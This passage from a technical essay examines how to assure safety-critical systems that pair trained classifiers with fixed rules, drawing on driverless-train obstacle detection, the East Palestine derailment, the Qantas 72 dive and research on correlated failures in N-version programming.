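A GoA 3 train runs without a driver but with other staff on board, and a GoA 4 train needs no staff on board. Driverless metros have run for years, but Meller and colleagues point out that they run only in closed, controlled environments. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues write in *Analysing Railway Accidents* (2024) that Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains in Australia need no obstacle detection because they cross desert.

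A regional line is much more open. A movement authority confirms that the route is locked and free of other trains, but ETCS has no sensor to detect a child or a fallen tree on the track. At GoA 2, the driver watches for such obstacles. At higher grades, a perception system has to do this, and Zeller and Schnitzer consider conventional automation insufficient. The trained model is then no longer advisory, because people's safety depends on it.

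If the model fails to report a child on the track, ETCS continues to allow full speed because the journey is safe according to its own data. A model that detects overheating wheel bearings can be overridden by a fixed temperature limit, but no single measurement identifies a person.

Engineers can still write partial rules, such as stopping the train if a camera fails or slowing it if a sensor measures thick fog. A more powerful rule limits the train's speed so that it can stop within the detector's range. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026), a report from the EU's rail research partnership, describes a driverless demonstrator that detected people at about 50 to 70 metres in a shunting yard, in daylight and good visibility. A train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared after a one-second delay can stop within those distances from about 28 and 33 km/h respectively.

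That may be fast enough for parking trains in a yard, but not for a regional service. A speed limit also doesn't help if the detector misses someone completely. The demonstrator's remaining misses were mainly in distant or crowded scenes. Most of its false alarms were for people standing safely behind the platform line and trains on neighbouring tracks in curves.

Removing the driver also makes other software safety-related. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) examines automatic driving functions other than perception and concludes that their failures could lead to catastrophic accidents.

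On lines without ETCS, the separation between train protection and the trained model would be weaker even if nobody walked onto the track. Europe's Rail's *D5.2* (2025) includes cases in which the perception system reads lineside signals. A trained model would then help determine how far the train may go, which ETCS would otherwise receive as a movement authority. Older protection such as Germany's PZB can force a train to brake when it passes a red signal, but it checks trains only at certain places.

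### safe.trAIn: an attempt at a safety case

The German project safe.trAIn tried to work out how a manufacturer could justify a learned obstacle detector on a driverless regional train. *Safe.trAIn*, a summary by the German standards institute DIN, lists partners from industry, research and testing organisations. Siemens coordinated the project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025.

Its perception system had two tasks. It had to detect people on the track, and it had to detect objects heavy enough to endanger passengers, such as trees, rocks and cars. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, describes the architecture:

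- Several detectors look for obstacles, using different sensors. Some are trained models, and at least one uses conventional software.
- Other components find the track and locate the train with satellite positioning and a map.
- A fusion component combines the results and takes account of how uncertain they are.
- A further component decides whether an object is an obstacle and how to respond.
- Monitors check the components and the whole system while it runs.

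The conventional detector is closest to an override rule because it can report a solid object on the track even if the trained models do not recognise it. But it is one of several inputs to a combined judgement, and a person who is far away or partly hidden may produce too little data for any of the detectors. Combining the detectors can miss fewer people than any one detector does, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that ETCS provides for speed.

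The project's safety argument has five parts, which its researchers call pillars: a suitable development process, redundancy in the architecture, an understanding of why the system gives its answers, testing with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. Developers may use strength in one part to make up for weakness in another. This is reasonable for problems such as poorly documented data, which both reviews and tests can reveal. It works less well if the same gap affects several parts, as when nobody thought to collect, simulate or test images of a person lying between the rails.

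One experiment shows why the third part is useful. It tested whether a network had learned the concepts "vehicle on the rails" and "person on the rails". The two concepts had identical scores for the network's obstacle category, which Zeller interprets as a sign that the network was responding to something common to their surroundings. A network that relies on context might do well on ordinary test images and still miss a person in an unusual setting.

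The fifth part includes a monitor for objects outside the system's specified operating conditions. In examples, it found a shopping trolley and a signal box that the specification did not cover. Like many such monitors, it itself relies on a trained model. Zeller notes that it is difficult to tell an unfamiliar object from the background.

To check for gaps in the argument, the researchers worked through a list of 22 possible concerns about AI, such as inaccurate labels in the training data. For each relevant concern, developers should set requirements that they can check and then collect evidence. Zeller and Schnitzer found suitable methods for many of the concerns but report four that the project could not show it had dealt with:

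- Simulated data may differ from real data in ways that matter.
- The model may be unreliable in rare or extreme situations.
- Developers may not have accounted for all the uncertainty in the model's output.
- Conditions on the railway may change after training.

The first two are especially serious here. Dangerous encounters are too rare for the project to have tested enough of them on real railways, so much of the evidence has to come from simulation. If the simulation is unrealistic in situations where the model performs poorly, the tests will not reveal the problem.

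The most important result was that the detector performed too poorly in tests for its intended use. Röhrig and Walter (2025) report this in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, which covers their assessment of an example safety case for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They also found that some of the tools for checking the AI were not adequately qualified and that the system's decisions were only partly explainable. However, they concluded that EN 50126 and EN 50129 can in principle apply to AI if specialists extend or interpret them for each case. The project therefore produced a plausible structure for a safety case, although the detector could not meet its requirements.

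Lennart Kilian of Siemens Mobility spoke at the Safety Critical Systems Club's seminar *New Developments in Rail Safety Systems* in December 2025. The abstract of the talk recommends hands-on understanding and a design that is not too complex. The warning about complexity is useful for an architecture in which engineers must assure every detector and monitor they add.

### How often may the detector fail?

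Under EU law, railway companies can show that the risk from a major change is acceptable by following an established code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. The obstacle detector has no code of practice of its own, and driverless metros are too different to serve as a comparison, so companies can either estimate the risk or compare the detector with a human driver.

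In *Risk Analysis for Automatic Train Operation*, Braband, Kinas and colleagues (2023) mainly took the first approach for the German project ATO-RISK. For each function, they judged how severe an accident could be and what else might prevent it, then looked up the required failure rate in a standard table. They used this partly qualitative method because Germany lacked the data for a fully numerical one. Thomas and Conrad summarise the resulting objectives for selected driving functions as SIL 1 or higher, reaching SIL 3 in exceptional cases.

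Braband and colleagues also had to decide whom the detector should protect. German law forbids people to enter the railway without permission, so they treat the law as an adequate control for trespassers and suicides. They require an explicit risk analysis for children, people with impairments and anyone who ends up on the track by accident. This distinction affects the calculated risk more than the detector's design, because a camera can't reliably tell a trespasser from someone who has slipped down an embankment. They still recommend detecting trespassers as well as possible.

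safe.trAIn set a target of a different kind, a *probability of failure on demand* of 1%. The detector may miss at most one in 100 of the people or obstacles it should detect. In machine-learning terms, it needs a *recall* of at least 99%:

recall = obstacles detected / (obstacles detected + obstacles missed)

Meller and colleagues explain that the project chose to measure failure on demand because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. They also give the safety target as SIL 2. The two figures are compatible under IEC 61508, which has a separate scale for rarely needed functions, where the upper limit of SIL 2 is 1%. However, EN 50129 uses only hourly rates, and Kilian acknowledges in the abstract that the project's choice caused controversy.

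A human driver should provide a more intuitive standard, but estimates of drivers' performance differ widely. Braband and colleagues estimated human error with two methods and obtained error rates between 0.1% and about 0.9% for an obstacle that the driver can clearly recognise. When it is not immediately clear whether an object is an obstacle, one method gave an error rate of up to 100%, while the other gave results up to 100 times lower.

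Lahneche and colleagues instead used collision records from a European regional network. Railways record collisions but rarely record when a driver stops in time, so the researchers had to estimate the number of obstacles. They assumed that a driver can never stop in time at night or in a curve, so every obstacle in those conditions leads to a recorded collision. They also assumed that obstacles are equally common in all conditions.

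Trains on the network did 41.55% of their running in daylight on straight track, but only 33.72% of the 611 usable collisions happened there. If drivers never prevented a collision, the two shares should be equal. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is therefore

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) ≈ 28%

The 95% confidence limits on the collision shares give a range of 16% to 40%. Over all conditions, the estimate is only 12%.

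The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Drivers avoid more collisions than estimated if people walk on the track more often by day, and fewer if wild animals, one of the most common obstacles in the records, cross mostly at night. Drivers can also see across some curves in open country, and even late braking makes a collision less severe. The study is still good evidence that drivers often cannot stop in time, but it doesn't establish an exact rate that a regulator could require.

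### Why the targets differ

Comparing an hourly failure rate with a miss rate requires an assumption about how often obstacles appear. Suppose a train runs for 4,000 hours a year and meets one dangerous obstacle in that time. If a failure means missing an obstacle, SIL 1 allows one miss per 100,000 hours, or 0.04 a year. The detector can therefore miss at most 4% of obstacles.

| Benchmark | Failures per obstacle | What counts as a failure |
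|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 4% | Missing the obstacle |
| safe.trAIn's target | 1% | Missing the obstacle |
| SIL 2 | 0.4% | Missing the obstacle |
| SIL 3 | 0.04% | Missing the obstacle |
| Driver, clearly recognisable obstacle | 0.1–0.9% | Not responding correctly |
| Driver, good visibility | 72% | Hitting the obstacle |
| Driver, all conditions | 88% | Hitting the obstacle |

The share of obstacles that a SIL allows a detector to miss depends on how often a train on the line meets one. If the train met an obstacle every month, SIL 1 would allow the detector to miss only about 0.3% of them. If it met one every 25 years, a detector that missed every obstacle would satisfy SIL 1. An hourly failure rate suits equipment that must work continuously, such as a signal. For a detector that is rarely needed, the probability of failure on demand is more informative, because it gives the chance that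 the detector will miss a person on the track.

The target also determines how much testing developers need. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 1% of obstacles, they need about 300 independent test encounters without a miss. A limit of 0.04% requires about 7,500. Either number is feasible in simulation, but 300 pictures of adults in orange jackets at midday would be almost no evidence that the detector can spot a child at dusk.

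Most of the gap between the 1% target and the driver's 72% comes from the difference between failing to detect an obstacle and hitting it. A driver may see a person and brake immediately but still hit them because the train needs more than a kilometre to stop. An automatic system would use the same brakes, so even if its detector recognised 99% of people at 300 metres, a train travelling at 160 km/h would only have slowed to about 142 km/h when it reached them.

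A fair comparison between obstacle detectors and drivers has to include distance, visibility and speed. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) provides some of the missing data, with 711 measurements of drivers' performance in controlled experiments. Regulators could use such data to require that a detector recognise obstacles at least as early and as reliably as drivers do in the same conditions. They would still have to decide whether this standard is good enough on lines where drivers can seldom stop in time.

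## What a fixed rule guarantees and what it cannot see

Most override rules capture less of the danger than the ETCS braking curve does. Engineers can read such a rule, test it on every input and prove its code correct, but people can still be harmed in situations its writers never considered.

### Four properties of a rule

People who praise fixed rules often run four properties together:

- A rule is *deterministic* if the same input always produces the same output.
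- It is *auditable* if a reviewer can trace why it acted.
- It is *correct* if it meets its specification.
- It is *complete* if its specification covers the danger.

The morphine pump's hourly limit is deterministic, auditable and correct, but not complete. Suppose the limit is 6 milligrams, and a patient who has had 5.5 in the past hour requests another 1. The pump withholds the dose, as it would every time in the same circumstances, and logs that the total would have reached 6.5. A test program has confirmed that the code follows the specification for every possible input, but the specification still allows an overdose for a frail patient.

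If a programmer had typed 60 instead of 6, the limit would still be deterministic and auditable, but it would be wrong. A reviewer would probably find the mistake as soon as the log showed a total of 9 milligrams. A trained network is usually deterministic but seldom auditable.

Determinism also depends on what counts as the input. The pump may refuse a 1-milligram dose at 2:00 and allow the same dose at 2:30, because an earlier dose is by then more than an hour old. A reviewer needs the stored total as well as the request to reproduce either decision. Popov and Strigini therefore include a program's stored variables in their definition of a demand.

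Premise 2 of the separation argument requires the rule to be complete, and premise 3 requires it to be correct. Determinism and auditability help engineers find mistakes but are not premises, and a rule with both properties can still make the same mistake every time.

Littlewood and Rushby call a simple safety channel that never fails dangerously "perfect" rather than "correct", because correctness is relative to detailed requirements, which are often wrong. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) raises the same concern in *In-flight upset* (2011), which reports widespread agreement that when software contributes to an accident, it has usually worked as designed and the flaw is in the requirements. In aerospace, the requirements typically omit some state of the system or some interaction between systems.

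### Why verification misses the gaps in a partial checker

Popov and Strigini give the example of a program that calculates the sine of a number between 0 and about 1.5, to within 5%. Over this range, the sine is never greater than 1 or greater than the number itself, so a simple checker could raise an alarm when the program's answer exceeds either limit. But this checker would accept any positive answer that is too low, such as 0.2 for an input of 1.5, where the right answer is almost 1.

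This checker is partial, and its gaps are "mandated by the checker's specification". An automated prover could show that the code applies both tests correctly to every possible input and output, and 0.2 would still pass. Someone has to compare the specification with the task itself to find the gap.

A complete checker flags every wrong answer unless the checker itself is implemented incorrectly. For a reversible calculation, it can work backwards from the output and compare the result with the original input. The check in Sha's sorting program is similarly strong because "in order" has an exact meaning. A safe dose has no exact definition, so the pump's limit can only be a partial check.

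Even a complete checker detects only departures from the main program's specification. If the specified dosing formula is wrong for children, a checker that verifies the arithmetic perfectly will still pass the wrong dose.

### Causes of blind spots

A rule that works as specified can fail to prevent harm for several reasons.

| Cause | Example on the pump | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity not measured | The hourly limit takes no account of breathing | Add a breathing sensor |
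| A threshold set too high | The limit is 6 milligrams, but a frail patient cannot tolerate 4 | Lower the limit, which leaves more patients in pain |
| A hazard nobody listed | A nurse connects a second pump, and each pump stays within its own limit | Search more widely for hazards, then change the rule |
| A misleading sensor | The breathing sensor mistakes movement of the bed for breathing | Compare it with a different kind of sensor |
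| A response that comes too late | The cut-off stops the flow, but morphine already in the body slows breathing further | Act earlier, for example on a falling trend |

Engineers can fix a bad threshold by changing a number in the rule, but the other gaps usually require new information or a different action. Unlisted hazards are the hardest to find. Engineers can ask how a sensor might mislead the rule or how long a recovery takes, but no question that specific would reliably lead them to the second pump.

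Premise 4 also doesn't protect against misleading sensors, because it requires only that the classifier cannot disturb the rule's inputs. A manufacturer could satisfy it by putting the breathing rule on its own processor, with its own sensor and power supply. The rule would still fail if the sensor registered the bed's movement as breathing. A real example is the pulse oximeter, which can overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin and so mislead a well-isolated rule.

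### East Palestine: a burning bearing below the limit

On 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing overheated and failed on the 23rd car of a 149-car Norfolk Southern freight train, and 38 cars derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Eleven of them were tank cars carrying hazardous materials, and three of these broke open and fed a fire. Nobody died as a direct result, but the evacuation affected about 2,100 residents for five days.

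The railway's *hot bearing detectors* used fixed rules and no trained model. Each detector stands beside the track and measures the heat of passing wheel bearings with infrared sensors. The detectors could not brake the train, so their strongest action was to alert the crew. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024), the system had these rules:

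- If a bearing was more than 200°F above the air temperature, the system sent a radio alarm to the crew and a message to the railway's monitoring desk.
- If it was between 170°F and 200°F above the air temperature, or 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of the axle, only the desk received a message.
- If successive detectors showed a rising trend or a sudden jump, again only the desk received a message.

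A healthy bearing is typically 20–25°F above the air temperature. The train passed 11 detectors in the last 120 miles or so.

| Time | Place | Bearing above air temperature | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:45–7:13 pm | Eight detectors | 21–44°F | No alert |
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38°F | No alert |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | 103°F | Message to the desk; a security camera filmed fire and sparks |
| 8:46 pm | New Waterford | No detector | A security camera filmed the bearing glowing |
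| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 253°F | Alarm to the crew and the desk |
| 8:54 pm | East Palestine | – | The train derailed |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also investigated, and its *East Palestine Train Derailment and Subsequent Hazardous Materials Release Illustrated Digest* gives the same last three readings but lists the train as passing Sebring ten minutes earlier.

At Salem, the bearing was visibly on fire, yet the detector recorded a temperature 67°F below the lowest fixed limit. According to Fortune's (2024) report on the NTSB's findings, heat from a burning bearing can take a while to reach the outside, where a detector can measure it. The detector therefore measured only a proxy for the danger. Tests after the accident showed that the detectors were working as intended.

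The rule for sudden jumps did trigger at Salem, 41 minutes before the derailment. Its message went to a single analyst who worked from home and monitored alerts from the railway's entire network. The analyst was dealing with three critical alarms on other trains and did not notice it. Even if the analyst had noticed it, the procedure called only for monitoring the bearing, talking to the crew and sending an email, with no deadline. It did not require anyone to stop or inspect the train.

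The rule had detected a problem, so this part of the failure was in the action it required. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that the crew might have found the failing bearing in time if the alert had required them to stop and inspect the train. It named the bearing's failure as the probable cause, and the desk's procedures and staffing as possible contributing factors.

The next detector, 19 miles away in East Palestine, measured the bearing at 8:52:45, and the crew heard the alarm 34 seconds later. The train derailed about a minute after that, although the engineer was already slowing for a red signal. The rule's condition and action were both right by then, but the alarm came too late to prevent the derailment.

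After the accident, the six largest railways promised to place detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop any train with a bearing more than 170°F above the air temperature. Fortune judged that neither measure was likely to have changed the outcome. The new limit would not have changed the response to any of the existing readings, because none fell between 170°F and 200°F.

Closer detector spacing might have helped. If the bearing had heated at a steady rate after Salem, it would have passed 200°F about 12 miles further on. A detector 15 miles from Salem would then have alerted the crew about 4 miles before the train reached East Palestine. But the railways promised only an average spacing, which still permits a 19-mile gap, and a failing bearing may not heat steadily. The NTSB called for more research and for rules on detectors, which no federal standards covered.

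### Learmonth: a false angle and a real dive

Misleading sensor data can also cause a false intervention. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet near Learmonth, Western Australia, when its flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries.

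The computers were following fixed rules meant to keep the aircraft under control when its *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high. At such an angle the wing can stall, losing much of its lift. Like Auto GCAS, these rules can override a human pilot.

Three units supplied the computers with measurements of the angle. ATSB describes how the computers handled them:

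1. They compared all three readings 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the middle reading for more than a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2.
3. If unit 1 or 2 jumped away from the middle reading, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the middle reading.

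One short spike did no harm, because it was over before the computers accepted a new value. On flight 72, unit 1 produced many spikes. One was too short for the computers to reject the unit, but it started the 1.2-second wait, and another spike was present when the wait ended. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and unit 1 was reporting 50.6, so the computers calculated

(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

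This value triggered two protective rules, which together moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. The captain immediately pulled back on the control stick, but this had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft descended 690 feet before returning to its previous altitude.

The software was deterministic, since Airbus reproduced the elevator movements in simulation, and auditable, since investigators traced those movements to one step in the algorithm. It was also correct in that the computers did what their specification required, but the specification did not cover two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

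Redundancy did not help much, because the computers shared this specification. Each computer had two channels, programmed by separate teams. After the first dive, the channels in the computer controlling the elevators disagreed, but only because they had sampled the data at slightly different moments. Another computer took over the elevators and made the same error two minutes and 41 seconds after the first dive, causing a second, less severe dive. Littlewood and Rushby cite the accident as evidence that sensor data processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

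The flaw came from an earlier correction. During a test flight in December 1991, the original algorithm rejected a correct reading because the two sensors on the other side of the aircraft were temporarily wrong. Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second wait. The company repeated its safety assessment, simulations and tests, but none of them revealed the new flaw.

Airbus's engineers had listed a dive that the crew could not counteract as a possible failure, but the only cause they identified was false data from two units at once. They calculated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. ATSB (2011) found that the company had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes from one unit. Published guidance would probably not have prompted it to do so. Investigators reviewed a sample of manuals and checklists and found none that specifically mentioned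 such a pattern.

Flight 72 was the only known dive of this kind in 28 million flight hours. Regulators classed the failure as hazardous, a category limited to about one event in 10 million hours, so the observed rate was within the limit. But a single event is weak evidence of the true rate, which could plausibly have been as high as one in 6 million hours, above the limit.

### What logs reveal and what they miss

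An audit log is good evidence of what a rule did wrong. The A330's flight recorder showed that the pilots' control inputs could not explain the elevator movements, which helped investigators trace the dives to false angle-of-attack readings.

A log can also show how often a rule intervenes. If the pump's limit normally blocks 4 in every 1,000 doses but blocks 12 after a model update, developers should investigate, even if nobody has been harmed. The model may be recommending more overdoses, or the hospital may be treating different patients.

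Cases where a rule should have acted but did not are much harder to find in a log. Suppose the pump receives 10,000 dose recommendations and its limit blocks 40 of them. Reviewers decide that 30 of the blocked doses were dangerous, so three-quarters of the interventions were justified. They cannot tell from this how many of the 9,960 doses that the pump delivered were dangerous.

The reviewers could examine a random sample of the delivered doses. If they checked 300 and found none dangerous, the true share could still be as high as about 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit), or roughly 100 doses. In that case the dose limit would have caught only 30 of 130 dangerous doses, or 23%. To rule this out, they would need a larger sample or other evidence, such as records of patients who needed emergency treatment for slow breathing.

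Logs are more useful if they include the rule's inputs as well as its interventions. Norfolk Southern's detectors stored every reading, so investigators could follow the bearing's temperature past ten detectors that had not alerted the crew. Engineers can also test a proposed rule on such data. For example, a rule that stopped a train whenever a bearing's reading rose by 50°F between detectors would have stopped this train at Salem, where the reading rose by 65°F. The railway could use old readings to count how many other trains the rule would have stopped, and inspection records to estimate how many of those stops would have been unnecessary.

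Replaying data cannot reveal a danger that the sensors never measured. At Salem, the detector's log contained only a reading of 103°F. The fire was visible on a security camera, but the railway did not own the camera and could not access it before the accident.

Some useful evidence also disappears. Twelve days after the derailment, the NTSB asked for more video from the locomotives, covering the last four detectors. The railway had already put the locomotives back into service, and new recordings had overwritten the old ones. On the A330, investigators had to infer from simulation that the spike that caused the first dive had lasted between 0.4 seconds and one second.

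### Correcting a rule for good

Engineers can often correct a fixed rule permanently once they understand its mistake. After the Learmonth accident, Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one of the three units no longer affects it (ATSB, 2011). This protects against every pattern of false data from a single unit, not just two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus also reviewed how the computers handled other measurements and added the lessons to its guidance for designers.

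Developers of a learned classifier can rarely make such a broad correction. If a model misses a person lying between the rails, they can retrain it on similar images and test it again. The retrained model may detect that person, but the developers cannot easily show that it will detect everyone in the same position, or that it still detects the people it detected before.

The 1991 correction shows that changing a fixed rule can also introduce a new error. But the rule had definite steps, so once investigators knew which pattern of inputs caused the problem, they could work out exactly what the computers would do with it. The faulty measuring unit had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another, but investigators never established what triggered this. The manufacturer could only improve the unit's ability to detect the fault if it happened again.

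A corrected rule is also easy to apply everywhere, and the railways did this when they agreed on a common limit of 170°F. Choosing a better limit is harder because it requires knowing how hot a failing bearing looks from outside.

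## The mathematics of failures that coincide

A rule with a blind spot can still protect people if the classifier seldom errs there. Premise 5 of the separation argument therefore requires that the classifier and the rule do not fail together more often than the safety analysis assumed. The simplest assumption is that their failures are independent, which lets engineers estimate the rate of joint failure by multiplying the two failure rates, but that estimate can be far too low.

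### The covariance formula

Let *x* be a situation the system may meet, such as a request for morphine from a frail patient. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the classifier errs dangerously in that situation, and *m*(*x*) the chance that the rule misses the danger. Averaging each over all situations, weighted by how often they occur, gives the classifier's overall rate of dangerous errors, E[*p*], and the rule's overall miss rate, E[*m*].

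Suppose that within any one situation, an error by the classifier makes a miss by the rule neither more nor less likely. Both then fail in that situation with probability *p*(*x*)*m*(*x*), and the overall rate of joint failure is the average of this product, E[*pm*]. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

P(both fail) = E[*p*]E[*m*] + Cov(*p*, *m*)

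The first term is the figure engineers get by multiplying the two failure rates, and the covariance corrects it. The covariance is positive if the rule tends to miss danger in the situations where the classifier tends to err, and negative if each tends to work best where the other is weakest.

### An example with 1% hard demands

Suppose that 99% of the pump's demands are ordinary and 1% are hard, perhaps because the patient is frail. The classifier errs on 0.1% of the ordinary demands and 20% of the hard ones. The rule misses 0.1% of the ordinary demands and 50% of the hard ones. In a million demands, the expected numbers are:

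| | Ordinary | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Classifier errs | 990 | 2,000 | 2,990 |
| Rule misses | 990 | 5,000 | 5,990 |
| Both fail | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

The classifier's error rate is 0.299% and the rule's miss rate is 0.599%. Multiplying them gives about 0.0018%, or 18 joint failures in a million demands. The true rate is about 0.1%, or 1,001 joint failures, 56 times as many. Almost all of them happen on the hard demands.

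The rule catches 1,989 of the classifier's 2,990 errors, so its coverage is about 66.5%. Suppose the developers retrain the classifier and cut its errors on ordinary demands tenfold, which reduces its total errors by about 30%, to 2,099. The rule was already catching nearly all of the errors that disappeared, so joint failures fall only from 1,001 to 1,000, and coverage drops to about 52%. The manufacturer could accurately report a much better classifier or a much worse safeguard, although patients are almost exactly as safe as before.

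Random testing could easily miss the problem. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen demands would include about ten hard ones and would have a 37% chance of showing no joint failure.

The calculation also depends on how finely engineers divide the demands, because it assumes that among hard demands, the classifier's errors are unrelated to the rule's misses. If the 20% of hard demands that the classifier gets wrong all lay within the 50% that the rule misses, there would be about 2,000 joint failures instead of 1,000. "Frail patient" may therefore be too broad a category. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows that the formula also holds for two fully known programs if *x* describes each demand completely. Each program then either fails on *x* or does not, so *p*(*x*) and *m*(*x*) are always 0 or 1. Nobody knows a real system that completely, but with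 finer categories the calculation misses less of the overlap.

### Why independent work does not give independent failures

The formula grew out of research on *N-version programming*, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority's answer. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed why programs written by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently, contrary to what early advocates had hoped.

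They imagined drawing a program at random from all the programs that teams might write for a task. The *difficulty* of a demand, θ(*x*), is the chance that this program fails on it. Two teams that work independently both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)², and averaging over demands gives

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance of the difficulty is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally difficult. In practice some demands are harder than others, so two programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate. When one program fails, the demand is probably a difficult one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. In the pump example, 1% of demands are hard, but 67% of the classifier's errors occur on them.

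Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with five possible demands and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of demands, but in this example both fail on 0.37%. When one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing on the same demand.

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all teams find the same demands difficult. Littlewood and Miller removed this assumption in 1989 by giving each development method its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance, as in the formula for the classifier and the rule, and can be negative.

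Suppose the pump's manufacturer replaces the rule with one designed around frail patients. The new rule misses only 0.1% of hard demands but 0.604% of ordinary ones, so its overall miss rate is still 0.599%. Joint failures fall from 1,001 per million demands to about eight, less than half the 18 expected if the two failed independently. A rule's average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects against a particular classifier's misses.

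Littlewood and Miller found positive correlation in data from a large experiment with separately written programs, and negative correlation in a second experiment with planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived and know of no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They also warn that a very different method can make the system worse if it produces much less reliable programs.

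A classifier and a fixed rule differ more than two programs written to one specification, so Littlewood and Miller's model fits them better. This difference gives some reason to hope for a lower covariance. But the pump's classifier and rule can both do badly with frail patients for unrelated reasons, the classifier because its training data included few of them and the rule because its limit is too high for them. Littlewood and colleagues similarly argue that even systems that deliberately use different functions and sensors need positive evidence for any claim of low correlation.

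### Twenty-seven programs and a dispute

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to work separately on programs for part of a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to process radar data, check 15 conditions and determine whether to launch an interceptor. It also had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

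The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right in more than 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The specification caused neither mistake. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs.

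The average failure rate was about 0.07% for a single program and 0.004% for three programs that voted, so the result was less damaging to N-version programming than people often assume. However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The average benefit is therefore weak evidence about any particular system.

Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at UCLA had developed N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They called the programming casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They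 also found no evidence that the UCLA study cited against them had tested for independence. That study had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input.

A NASA-led team that included one of these critics then tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs, and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). This answers the claim that the earlier result came from one careless experiment. Both studies used small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they studied. But their critics lacked evidence that better methods produce independent failures.

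Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that testing cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme levels of reliability the most critical systems need. The subject has recently become practical again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started using language models to generate many versions of a program, which removes much of the cost. Versions from the same model may well share mistakes, as the students' programs did.

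### Coverage belongs to the pair

Popov and Strigini show that a checker's coverage depends on which errors the main program makes. Engineers are therefore wrong to assume, as they often do, that a "99% checker" would catch 99% of errors in any system. The sine checker that flags only answers that are too high would catch every large enough error from a program that always errs upwards, but none from a program that always errs downwards.

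Knight and Leveson's data provide a real example. Suppose program 20, from Irvine, had been a backup for the programs from Virginia, so that harm occurred only when both failed.

| Main program | Its failures | Program 20 also failed | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 9 | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Program 6 | 1,149 | 3 | 99.7% |
| Program 3 | 2,297 | 325 | 86% |
| Program 8 | 323 | 323 | 0% |

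Program 20 failed in only 936 of the million cases, but these included every case in which program 8 failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed together even once.

It is tempting to measure coverage separately for each type of demand and then average the results according to how common each type is. For the original pump, the rule catches 99.9% of errors on ordinary demands and 50% on hard ones, so this method gives

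0.99 × 99.9% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 99.4%

The true coverage is 66.5%, because the average should be weighted by the classifier's errors, two-thirds of which occur on hard demands. Popov and Strigini warn that weighting by demands can overstate or understate coverage, so engineers cannot use the result even as a cautious estimate.

Another common method is to plant faults in a program and count how many the checker catches. Popov and Strigini accept this for faults caused by cosmic radiation, because a stronger beam of the same radiation should produce the same kinds of fault more quickly. They see no reason to trust it for programming mistakes, because planted mistakes may be nothing like real ones. A manufacturer would have the same problem if it tested the pump's limit with random overdoses. The limit might block 99% of them but miss most of the classifier's real errors, which could be smaller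 doses that are still too high for frail patients.

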